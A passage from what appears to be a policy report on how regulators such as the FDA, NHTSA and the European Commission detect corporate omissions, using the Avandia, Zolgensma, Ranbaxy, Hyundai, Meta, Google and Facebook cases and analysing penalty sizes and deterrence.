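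The email also reflects badly on the FDA. The agency had evidently reached its own estimate nearly two weeks before Nissen's paper came out, so a lack of data wasn't its problem by then. Posting the results online allowed outsiders to raise the alarm without waiting for the company or the regulator.

Senate investigators reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents and concluded that GSK had known of possible heart risks for several years. The Senate Finance Committee's leaders said in *Baucus, Grassley Find Company Failed to Promptly Alert FDA about Drug Risks* (2010) that internal emails showed attempts to play down safety findings as early as 2000. In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia* (2010), GSK denied concealing safety information and called the staff report inaccurate and unbalanced.

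GSK cited the RECORD trial in its defence. But according to the Senate staff, the company had known since at least 2004 that RECORD was too small to answer questions about heart safety. One of the trial's authors worried in an email that Nissen might add the heart problems seen in RECORD to his own analysis and strengthen his case.

In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical reviewer, read patients' case files from RECORD, a trial of the drug Avandia (rosiglitazone), instead of relying on the published totals. He found at least a dozen patients on Avandia who appeared to have had serious heart problems that the trial hadn't counted. Doctors and patients in RECORD knew who was taking Avandia, so their expectations could have affected which problems they reported. The FDA's advisers heard an analysis of the trial that July, and *Rosiglitazone: what went wrong?*, an investigation by the medical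 journal BMJ, called it "damning". In September the FDA restricted the drug's use, and European regulators suspended it.

Reading case files is slow, and the FDA did it only after three years of public controversy. But no one could have found these patients by reading a summary, however carefully.

### A real omission and a doubtful harm

The FDA then required GSK to have independent experts re-examine RECORD. A team at Duke University reviewed the trial's records and again found no significant increase in heart attacks or deaths. The FDA's advisers discussed the results in June 2013, and the agency lifted most of its restrictions that November.

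Nissen was not convinced. He asked to speak to the advisers about the limits of re-examining an old trial, but the FDA did not invite him, according to a blog published by NEJM, which had printed his original paper. He had a point, because the Duke team could not recover events that the trial's clinics had never recorded. His own method also had limits, and a commentary in MDedge described pooled analyses like his as "messy and imprecise at best".

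In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data about Avandia, as part of a $3 billion settlement that covered several drugs. Avandia probably caused far fewer heart attacks than people feared in 2007, and perhaps none, although its label still warns of heart failure.

Regulators should therefore judge an omission by what the firm knew when it withheld the data. If they punished only omissions that turned out to hide real dangers, a company with worrying but uncertain data could withhold it and hope the danger wasn't real. The Avandia controversy also led the FDA to ask for heart-safety assessments of new diabetes drugs from 2008, which was worthwhile whether or not Avandia was harmful.

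### Inspecting the original records

Reanalysis is reliable only if the data are genuine. To check this, FDA inspectors visit clinics and laboratories and compare original records, such as hospital charts, with what the company submitted. They can find invented patients or altered results, but they have time to visit only some of the sites in a large trial.

The case of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a fatal muscle-wasting disease, shows that inspections are valuable but can come late. AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, made the drug, which went on sale in 2019 at $2.1 million per patient.

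AveXis had tested the strength of early batches on mice bred to have the same disease. Staff wrote each mouse's dates of birth and death on a card attached to its cage, copied them onto data sheets and calculated the median survival time. Untreated mice lived about 15 days.

Changing a single date could make a batch look stronger. Suppose five treated mice lived 18, 20, 22, 25 and 30 days, a median of 22. If someone records the mouse that lived 20 days as having lived 39, the median rises to 25.

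| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | An employee alleges that two senior executives altered mouse data or told others to |
| 26 March | AveXis interviews the employee and decides to investigate further |
| 3 May | AveXis puts both executives on leave |
| 24 May | The FDA approves Zolgensma |
| 28 June | AveXis tells the FDA about the manipulation |
| 24 July to 2 August | FDA inspectors visit the San Diego laboratory |

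Altering data is fraud, but AveXis's decision not to tell the FDA about the altered data for 15 weeks was selective disclosure, and it affected the agency's judgement. *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma* (Mezher, 2019) describes an internal FDA memo in which Wilson Bryan called the mouse test critical for showing that the product in the early human trial was comparable to the later version. Bryan thought the FDA would still have approved the drug, but not by its target date of 31 May.

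The inspectors' report (FDA, 2019) lists five problems, including incomplete laboratory records and staff who did not follow test procedures. One page of a four-page form was printed the day before the other three, and apparently nobody noticed. A scale used to weigh mice kept no log of changes, so inspectors could not have told whether anyone had edited its readings.

More seriously, AveXis had seen some of the discrepancies before the employee came forward. In August 2018, its staff found errors in the survival times recorded for individual mice. Most were off by one day, which the company attributed to confusion over how to count days. Four were off by 2 to 19 days, and the inspectors found no record that anyone had looked for the cause. AveXis applied for approval less than six weeks later.

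An unexplained error is weaker evidence than an accusation of tampering, so this doesn't prove that AveXis knew of manipulation when it applied. But an inspector who had visited that autumn could have asked about those four mice without an insider's help.

The inspectors also found no explanation in the company's file of why it had waited until 15 May to open a formal quality report, and no plan to audit other data that might have been affected.

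### Why AveXis paid no penalty

In its reply, AveXis (2019) said the two executives would have seen a formal report in the quality system and might have interfered with the evidence. It had therefore hired outside lawyers, who needed about 2,000 hours to compare thousands of records. AveXis dismissed the two executives in August, though they denied the allegations. The company said the manipulation had not affected patient safety or product quality, and that it had followed standard industry practice by finishing its preliminary investigation before telling the FDA.

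AveXis reasonably feared interference, but that explains only why it didn't open an internal report in March. It could have told the FDA in confidence. The executives had also been on leave for three weeks by the time of the approval, so the company had little left to protect by staying silent.

FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* warned that August of possible civil or criminal penalties. But the agency closed the case in March 2020 without imposing any. It said the conditions its inspectors had seen did "not meet the threshold for regulatory action" (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*).

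That addresses how the laboratory was run, but the FDA's main complaint was the late disclosure. The agency has not publicly explained why it did not punish the delay. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis* (2020) suggests that several things may have helped: Novartis had brought AveXis under its own quality system, the altered data had not affected the product, and the company had promised to report future allegations quickly. Brennan worried that other companies might conclude that they could also delay disclosure until after approval.

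AveXis promised to tell the FDA about any credible allegation affecting the data in an application within five business days. If it had done this in 2019, counting the five days from its interview with the employee, the FDA would have known by 2 April, more than seven weeks before approval. The promise's weak point is that the company decides which allegations are credible.

### Inspection findings that never reached the journals

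Even when inspectors find misconduct, doctors may not hear about it. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, studied this in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015). He used FDA documents to identify 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites. The inspectors had found false information in 22 of the trials, inadequate or inaccurate records in 35, and problems with how researchers reported side effects in 14.

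These trials led to 78 journal articles, of which only three mentioned the problems. Seife found no corrections or retractions that acknowledged them either.

The FDA had heavily redacted many of the documents, often hiding which drug or trial an inspection concerned, so Seife probably missed some cases. His results also don't show how common misconduct is, because he looked only at trials in which inspectors had already found it. One dishonest clinic doesn't necessarily invalidate a trial with a hundred sites, but readers can't judge how much the bad data mattered if they don't know about it.

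In Turner's study, the companies had given the FDA evidence that doctors lacked. In this case, the FDA had produced the missing evidence itself and could have published it with the names of the trials.

### Looking for harm after approval

A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. After approval, companies therefore have to pass on reports of side effects to the FDA, within 15 days if the side effect is both serious and unexpected. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the FDA, so the agency has a source that the company doesn't control.

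This works well for strange events but badly when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. If a drug turns patients' skin blue, somebody will report it. But many people with diabetes have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Avandia had little reason to suspect the pill. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so the FDA can't calculate a rate from them alone.

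The FDA can require a company to run another study to fill such gaps. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of these studies running behind schedule. But RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that companies had completed the follow-up work for nearly nine out of ten drugs that came with such obligations at approval, and had published most of the results. Both can be true because a study can finish years late and still count as complete, though doctors will have prescribed the drug without its results in the meantime.

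### A complete list that the FDA rarely enforces

A 2007 law requires companies and researchers to post the results of most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that this applies whether the results are good or bad, and whether or not the product wins approval. The duty does not cover Phase 1 trials, the earliest in humans, so a company can abandon a drug at that stage without posting anything.

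Many companies and researchers don't post trial results when the law requires it. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law had no results posted. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The commissioner, Marty Makary, complained that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", though some of the trials had public funding and some results may have been held up in the database's quality checks.

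Trial registration made that estimate possible and let the FDA find the gaps without a tip or a lawsuit. NHTSA can't do this for crashes because there is no advance register of them.

But in the reminders, the FDA asked only for voluntary compliance. The next step is a formal warning called a pre-notice, followed by a public notice of noncompliance. If the company doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of the public notice, the FDA can fine it. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors* puts the fine at up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year.

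In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices since April 2021 and no fines. Two of the recipients were individual doctors, and none was among the largest drug companies. At a rate of eight notices in about five years, sending notices for 3,000 trials would take about 2,000 years. The list somewhat understates enforcement because it omits anyone who complied after a pre-notice.

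The notices seem to work. RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines* reports that Acceleron Pharma ignored an earlier letter but posted its negative results within a day of receiving the first notice. It is hard to see why the FDA sends so few, since a notice costs far less than an inspection.

The FDA has since sent more noncompliance letters. Duchesnay and Addex received theirs in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). The European Medicines Agency has also begun to enforce its rules on publishing results, and its speed surprised campaigners, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

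In July 2025 the FDA also released more than 200 complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it won't approve a drug in its current form. Before that, the public usually had to rely on the company's own description of the rejection. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency's plans for 2026 include a rule allowing it to release such letters proactively. Anyone could then compare a company's press release with the letter and see which of the FDA's objections the company had left out.

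## What do whistleblowers and compelled documents reveal?

Employees can sometimes tell a regulator that a record exists, where the company keeps it and why the company did not disclose it. Inspections and tests usually do not explain the company's silence, even when an inspector finds a gap in a laboratory's records or a road test shows that a car pollutes too much. Regulators also have legal powers to demand records, and these powers work much better when regulators know what to ask for.

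### Two inspections of the same Ranbaxy plant

In August 2004, Dinesh Thakur's boss at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker, asked him to check the company's test data. World Health Organization inspectors had found that a contractor's tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs gave identical results for different patients. Thakur's team compared the company's manufacturing data with its claims to regulators. Eban (2013) reports in *Dirty medicine* that Thakur's boss told a board committee that data for over 200 products in more than 40 countries were partly fabricated. In Brazil, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of 163 products.

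Most of this was fraud, but Ranbaxy's response to the WHO was selective disclosure. The company withdrew the seven AIDS drugs tested by the contractor and promised to retest them, which some AIDS campaigners praised. Executives had decided not to disclose the other problems.

The FDA knew almost nothing about this. Its inspectors had visited Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and found no problems. Thakur resigned in April 2005 and contacted the agency that August. He warned that Ranbaxy fabricated documents overnight during inspections, so FDA officials recommended that inspectors collect every document on the day they asked for it.

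The FDA then gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as was standard for overseas plants. Former colleagues told Thakur that senior executives were camping out at the plants to produce paperwork, and he passed this on. When the inspectors arrived in February 2006, they still found that staff routinely discarded raw data. Storage chambers were full of drug samples, with no logbooks to identify them or show when they had arrived.

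These two inspections, 14 months apart, are the closest this case comes to an experiment on the value of a tip. The comparison is imperfect because Ranbaxy had decided in the meantime to move production of its American drugs to Paonta Sahib, and conditions there may have changed.

The government acted slowly. The FDA stopped considering new applications from the plant in June 2006 but did not block imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs until September 2008. It had approved 11 of them after Thakur first made contact. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in May 2013, nearly eight years after his first email, and agreed to pay $500 million.

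Before Thakur resigned from Ranbaxy, the company's auditors spent ten weeks going through his department's books, and the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. Thakur says its computer staff planted the evidence. After resigning, he had no steady job and hired guards for his home. He eventually received about $48.6 million from the settlement, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

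### What NHTSA didn't know about Hyundai's engines

NHTSA knew much more about Hyundai before its tip arrived. In June 2015, it had asked the company about stalling engines, and Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonatas that September. In its filing, quoted in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Hyundai blamed metal debris from manufacturing and said its factory had introduced a better cleaning process in April 2012. This explanation gave NHTSA little reason to ask about later models.

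In August 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer on Hyundai's quality strategy team, flew from South Korea to Washington to meet NHTSA. He brought 250 pages of internal documents on the engine and nine other alleged faults, according to the Taipei Times (2017). Citing a report by his team, he told the agency that the engine's design was also to blame, so Hyundai would have to fix many more cars, at great expense. The company denied his allegations.

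NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination*, which does not name Kim, says the agency had been unaware of critical information about the quality strategy team and probably would not have learned about it without him. NHTSA could have demanded the team's reports at any time, but it first had to know that they mattered. Kim also explained how the Korean parent company made decisions for both Hyundai and Kia, and his information helped NHTSA disprove Kia's explanation of why it had not recalled cars sooner.

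The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened two investigations in May 2017. In November 2020, Hyundai and Kia agreed to penalties totalling $210 million, of which they paid $81 million in cash. Hyundai disputed the agency's assertions.

Three months after Kim's trip, Hyundai fired him for allegedly leaking trade secrets. It also sued him, and the police investigated. A South Korean anti-corruption commission ruled that he should get his job back, but he resigned after a month, according to The Truth About Cars' *Company Whistleblower Behind Latest Recall of 240,000 Hyundai, Kia Vehicles* (2017). Hyundai then agreed to drop its legal action.

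In November 2021, NHTSA gave Kim $24.3 million, its first whistleblower award. He had learned about the American reward law from a training course Hyundai provided, according to Inquirer's *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up* (2021).

### Research that Meta allegedly did not want

The most serious allegation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is that it avoided creating or keeping evidence. Six current and former employees gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents about Meta's research on children and other users. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

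Officials already knew that Meta had worrying research about teenagers, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked some in 2021. The new witnesses described how the company had allegedly controlled its research since then. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn wrote that lawyers reviewed sensitive studies at every stage and edited nearly all his reports. He said they rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results.

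In one interview in Germany, a teenage boy described strangers making sexual approaches to him and a younger child through Meta's virtual-reality headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, according to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025). If so, only the people in the room could have told a regulator that it existed.

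Meta denied the allegations. A spokesperson told Fox News that the claims relied on "selectively leaked internal documents" chosen to create a false narrative. Meta said that it had never banned research on young people and had approved nearly 180 virtual-reality studies since 2022, on issues including youth safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.

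Sattizahn replied that the researchers had not interviewed anyone under 13 or collected identifying details, and that the mother had consented. He added that nobody had alleged a total ban, and that the whistleblowers had run many of the studies Meta counted. Meta could have approved all 180 studies and still removed the worst findings from some, so the number of studies doesn't settle the dispute.

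Meta's complaint about selective leaking is worth taking seriously because whistleblowers, like firms, can leave out documents that weaken their case. A regulator can address this by using the leaked pages to decide what to request, then reading the rest of the file.

The group went to Congress in May 2025, according to The Federalist's *Meta Muzzled Child Safety Findings On Virtual Reality Platforms, Researchers Tell Congress* (2025), and got a hearing four months later. That was quick, but a Senate subcommittee can't fine a company. The personal consequences are less clear than in the other two cases. Both witnesses had left Meta before testifying. Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers warned researchers of "negative outcomes" if they did not follow legal advice.

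### Turning a lead into documents

An agency that has a lead usually begins with an information request, like NHTSA's letter to Tesla about late crash reports. Some of these requests are compulsory, such as the Special Order NHTSA sent to Hyundai Motor America during an investigation. Even an incomplete answer is useful because it commits the company to a specific account, which investigators can later compare with its internal documents.

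The next step is to stop the company from destroying records. Under US law, a company must suspend routine deletion once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers normally send employees a "litigation hold", a notice listing what they have to keep. A court can also order the company to preserve particular records. The date this duty begins is important because the company has to explain why any file disappeared after it.

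A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. Agencies generally can't enforce one themselves. The FTC (2009), the US consumer protection and competition agency, explained in a petition concerning the drugmaker Boehringer that it can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena when a company refuses to comply.

Investigators can also subpoena someone else who has the same documents. Ranbaxy had hired the consultancy Parexel to audit its Paonta Sahib plant. The Department of Justice subpoenaed Parexel in September 2007 and Ranbaxy that December, according to PharmAsia News' *Ranbaxy Internal Audit Disclosure Highlights U.S. FDA Policy Exceptions*. The department asked Parexel for drafts, interview notes and emails as well as final reports. If Ranbaxy left out an audit, investigators could find it in Parexel's files.

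Companies may withhold privileged communications, which are confidential exchanges with their lawyers about legal advice. But they must normally list what they withhold in a privilege log, with enough detail for the other side to challenge each claim of privilege. The log is evidence that a document exists, even if outsiders never read it. If the two sides disagree, a judge can read the document in private.

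Ranbaxy claimed that the Parexel audits were privileged because its lawyers had hired the consultants. But it also showed selected parts of them to the FDA, hoping the agency would start approving its drugs again. The Department of Justice accused Ranbaxy of using the audits to its advantage while withholding the facts behind them.

The FDA kept asking for the full audits. A court later found that Ranbaxy had lost an application for the antibiotic clarithromycin because it refused to hand them over, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Parexel audit reports come under scrutiny thanks to Ranbaxy's FDA lawsuit* (2015). In July 2008, prosecutors asked a court to enforce the subpoenas. They withdrew the request about two months later, satisfied with the documents they had received.

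Sworn testimony helps investigators find documents they did not get from a written request. They can ask an employee which reports she wrote, who received them and where the company stored them, and then check whether the company handed them over. Lying under oath is a crime, so an employee who lies to protect the company risks prosecution herself.

An unannounced inspection gives the company no time to prepare. Around 2007, the FDA usually inspected American drug plants without warning, while foreign plants could get weeks of notice. In February 2007, federal agents with a warrant searched Ranbaxy's New Jersey headquarters and took its computers. A judge will issue a search warrant only if there is already evidence that a crime probably occurred, so an agency often needs information from an insider before it can search.

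### Four documents that Meta wanted back

A dispute over legal privilege also centred on Meta's lawyers. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, and the company began handing over documents the next year. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta, which took them back.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four documents privately before issuing her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* in October 2025. In the order, she described messages in which researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings or block studies. In two of the documents, the reason given was that government investigators could use the research against Meta.

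Williams ordered Meta to return the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

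Other judges have not settled the matter. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported that a federal judge in California decided in January 2026 that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July, the District's appeals court let Williams's order stand because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the court did not necessarily agree with her.

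The four documents still give some support to Sattizahn's account of how lawyers influenced research. They came from Meta's own files, so Meta can't dismiss them as a selective leak. But they concern teenagers' mental health and exposure to harmful content, and do not confirm that anyone deleted the German recording.

### How investigators noticed Google's missing chats

From 2008, Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone turned on the "history" setting, according to the ABA Journal. The US government sued the company in 2020 for illegally monopolising internet search. The Department of Justice argued that Google should have stopped deleting chats in mid-2019, when it reasonably expected to be sued. Instead, Google left employees to decide which chats to save, and few, if any, saved them.

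Investigators could tell that Google employees' messages were missing because other messages had survived. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* describes a government filing containing chats in which employees asked each other to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects. If a conversation stops just after such a request, investigators know who was talking, when, and perhaps what about. They can then question those people under oath.

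The Department of Justice said that Google did not stop the deletion until just before the government requested sanctions in February 2023. Google responded partly by blaming the government for not realizing sooner what was happening. That does not excuse the deletion, but an agency can take the simple precaution of asking, at the start of every investigation, what the company deletes automatically, how soon, and whether it has switched the deletion off.

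Three judges considered the missing chats and responded differently. In a case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that the company "did nothing in the way of auditing or monitoring" whether employees were saving chats, according to *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. He made Google pay some of the other side's legal fees. He also decided that jurors could infer, but didn't have to, that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google, much as the buyers in Grossman's apple example assume the worst when a seller withholds information.

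Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, imposed no sanctions in August 2024. He had found Google liable without needing to presume anything about the chats. He warned that a company that leaves employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril", according to Legal Dive. In the third case, about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema criticised Google's "systematic disregard of the evidentiary rules", as quoted in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, but she too found the company liable without relying on the missing messages.

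Mehta's approach makes sense for deciding a single case, but it gives companies an incentive to delete evidence. A company faces no added penalty for the deletion if the surviving evidence is strong enough to lose it the case anyway, and the deletion may save it if that evidence is weak. Donato's approach is a better deterrent, provided that jurors assume the deleted messages were at least as damaging as they actually were.

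### Why many omissions never produce a tip

Regulators can't control when a tip arrives. Thakur investigated Ranbaxy's data because a new boss, two months into the job, told him to. Kim moved to the team that handled recalls only in 2015. Even when many employees know about a problem, they may not report it. More than 100 people attended the Cruise meeting where staff discussed the car's second movement, yet there is no public sign that any of them contacted a regulator on their own initiative.

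Kim's experience helps explain why. "There are just too many things to lose," he told a reporter in 2017, more than four years before his award. Confidentiality agreements can add to the fear, because an employee may not know whether she can legally give company documents to an agency. Hyundai also obtained a court injunction that kept reporters from reviewing the internal report Kim had cited, so the public could not check his claims against it.

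Demanding more documents can also discourage companies from writing them. The FDA doesn't normally read a drugmaker's internal quality audits, because it fears that auditors would leave out anything embarrassing if it did. Ranbaxy argued that companies would hire less thorough auditors if prosecutors could obtain their reports. That is a good reason not to read honest audits during routine inspections, but a weak one when there is evidence of fraud. The FDA's policy makes exceptions for litigation and search warrants. During routine inspections, the agency can ask a company to certify that it carried out its audits and corrected any problems, without reading the reports.

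Anyone who requests documents also relies on the company to search for them properly. Tesla said it could not find crash data that an outside expert later recovered from the car.

There is some evidence on how often insiders expose corporate wrongdoing, though it comes from securities fraud. In an earlier paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed only 17%, but that was still more than industry regulators (13%), auditors (10%) or the securities regulator (7%).

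These figures don't show how likely a tip is to succeed, because they exclude tips that led nowhere. Thakur's tip could easily have been one of them, since nobody replied when he first wrote to regulators under a pseudonym and in deliberately broken English.

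## Which penalties and incentives make firms report fully?

Detecting more omissions changes how firms behave only if getting caught costs them something. In the simplest economic model, a firm does better to report fully when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from silence.

Suppose a carmaker would save $10 million by leaving a fault out of a report. If the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If the chance is 50%, anything above $20 million is enough. (This assumes that the carmaker keeps the $10 million either way. If discovery also forces it to pay for the repairs it avoided, the thresholds fall to $190 million and $10 million.)

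Detection and punishment are partly interchangeable. An agency that catches 5% of omissions can deter firms as well as one that catches 50%, provided its fines are ten times as large. Large fines look cheaper than better detection because a legislature can raise the maximum fine at almost no cost, while inspectors and laboratories cost money every year.

But detection also lets the regulator learn about the fault, a benefit the formula leaves out. If the threat of a fine doesn't deter the carmaker, a regulator with a 5% detection rate will probably never learn about the fault, and people will keep driving the car.

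### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the company can pay. A start-up worth $50 million can't pay a $200 million fine, so at a 5% detection rate no fine will deter it from an omission worth more than $2.5 million.

Setting penalties by the chance of detection alone assumes that punishment always follows detection. The FDA found out that AveXis had waited 15 weeks to report altered data, but imposed no penalty. If an agency detects half of all omissions but punishes only a fifth of those it detects, the chance of punishment is 10%, and the penalty for an omission that gains a firm $10 million has to exceed $100 million to deter it.

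Delay weakens penalties further. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty nearly eight years after Dinesh Thakur first contacted the FDA. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a dollar due in eight years as worth 47 cents today, which raises the $200 million threshold to about $430 million. The executives who chose silence may have left by then, and the shareholders will pay the fine.

Some omissions involve no calculation. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not know that the car had dragged anyone, so the threat of a fine could not have made him mention it. At best, it could have led Cruise to have someone better informed check his draft.

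Very large penalties can also backfire. Once a company has left something out, the threat of a $200 million fine gives it a strong reason to destroy the evidence, as some Volkswagen employees did when an admission was near. Honest companies may send the agency every document they have to be safe, which makes the serious faults hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. Officials may hesitate to ruin a company over what could have been a mistake.

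### NHTSA's maximum fines

In its October 2025 letter to Tesla about late crash reports, NHTSA warned that an incomplete, inaccurate or late answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The total for a connected series of violations cannot exceed $139,356,994. The same limits apply to the crash reports, because NHTSA demands both the reports and the answers under the same section of federal law.

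The penalty amounts have not changed since then. Vought (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the annual increase.

At the full daily rate, a company would take over 13 years to reach the cap with one late report, but about 50 days with 100. NHTSA's letter to Tesla listed 123 suspect reports. If all of them broke the rules and NHTSA treated them as a single series, Tesla would reach the cap on the 41st day. NHTSA had described the delays as several months or more, so for most of that time another day's delay would have added nothing to the maximum fine.

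The cap also limits what NHTSA can deter. A $139 million penalty outweighs gains of up to about $7 million if the chance of detection is 5%, and up to about $70 million if it is 50%. A recall of a popular model can easily cost more than $70 million.

Strangely, the specific penalty for lying is far smaller than the one for refusing to answer. According to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, someone who knowingly submits materially false information and certifies it as accurate faces a fine of at most $6,823 a day, up to a total of $1,364,624. That total is about 1% of the cap for refusing to answer. A liar may face the larger penalty too, since NHTSA's letter counts an inaccurate answer as a failure to respond. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

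### What five companies paid

Authorities have penalized missing evidence in very different ways. The third column of the table lists penalties for the omission or misstatement alone, and the fourth lists sanctions that also punished the underlying conduct or addressed the danger.

| Company | What it kept from the authority | Penalty for that alone | Broader sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Its car had dragged a pedestrian | $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to California's utilities commission | Suspension of both driverless permits |
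| Volkswagen | Its diesels had a defeat device | Not separated | $4.3 billion |
| GSK | Certain safety data on Avandia | Not separated | Part of a $3 billion settlement over several drugs |
| Novartis (AveXis) | For 15 weeks, an allegation that executives had altered mouse data | None | None |
| Facebook | It could match its users with WhatsApp's | €110 million | None |

Cruise's three fines total about $2.1 million. Even if the company had been certain of getting caught, they would have deterred it only if staying silent was worth less than that.

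California's share was particularly small. Cruise first offered $75,000, and the state's utilities commission (CPUC) asked why the company should not pay $112,500 or some other amount. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* reports that the final $112,500 came to $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the commission lacked a full account. This was the most the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024).

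The supervision that came with the fines may matter more, because it increases the chance of detecting the next omission, which a fine does not. Cruise had to give NHTSA a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter for two years, with an optional third, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four that lacked details about how its software had behaved. The criminal settlement added three years of obligations, including annual reports to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. That office could revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms.

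The utilities commission also made Cruise send its reports of California collisions to both the commission and NHTSA. This condition was sensible because Cruise had given five sets of officials different accounts of the same crash.

Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty was about $7,350 for each of the 585,000 cars involved. It covered both the cheating and the concealment, so the penalty for concealment alone is unknown. GSK pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA safety data on Avandia, but its $3 billion settlement also covered conduct involving other drugs. For comparison, Avandia's sales were about $3.4 billion a year before the controversy over its safety.

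AveXis had a lot to gain from an approval on schedule. At $2.1 million per patient, a delay that postponed 50 treatments would have deferred about $105 million in sales. AveXis may not have had this in mind, but another company comparing the gain with the penalty would see that AveXis received no penalty.

### How Facebook's own product exposed it

Facebook notified the European Commission in August 2014 that it planned to buy the messaging company WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine the two companies' data on individuals. Facebook said, both in the notification form and in reply to a later question, that it could not reliably match the accounts automatically. The Commission approved the purchase that October.

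In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The announcement contradicted what Facebook had said in 2014, though it did not prove that matching users' accounts had been possible then. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) states that it had been technically possible and that Facebook staff had known about it.

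The announcement was public, so the Commission had to do little more than remember Facebook's old answers to notice the contradiction. An agency can look for such contradictions deliberately by listing the factual claims behind an approval and checking them against the company's later products. This method is slow. The Commission waited two years for its clue, and it would have found nothing if WhatsApp had never used the feature.

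The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for giving misleading information in a merger case, even if the company was only negligent. It fined Facebook after finding that the company had been at least negligent, so it didn't have to prove that Facebook planned to deceive it. Cleary Gottlieb (2017), a law firm, noted that the fine was much larger than the few earlier ones for similar conduct.

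Facebook's fine for giving the European Commission a misleading answer was about 0.6% of what it paid for WhatsApp ($120 million against $19 billion, according to Rappler). It is more useful to compare the fine with what Facebook gained from the answer, which may have been very little. The Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts, and had concluded that the purchase would still not harm competition.

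But Facebook could not have been sure of that in 2014. Suppose it believed that an accurate answer carried a 10% risk of losing the deal, and that WhatsApp was worth $1 billion more to it than the price. The misleading answer would then have been worth an expected $100 million, and a $120 million fine would have deterred Facebook only if the chance of detection was above 83%.

The Commission fined Facebook even though the missing fact would not have changed its decision. The FDA did not penalize AveXis, whose altered data had not affected the product. The Commission's approach deters omissions better, as the Avandia case also suggested. If only one omission in five turns out to matter and an agency punishes only those, its fines have to be five times as large to deter firms as much as fining every omission would.

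### Suspending permits and refusing approval

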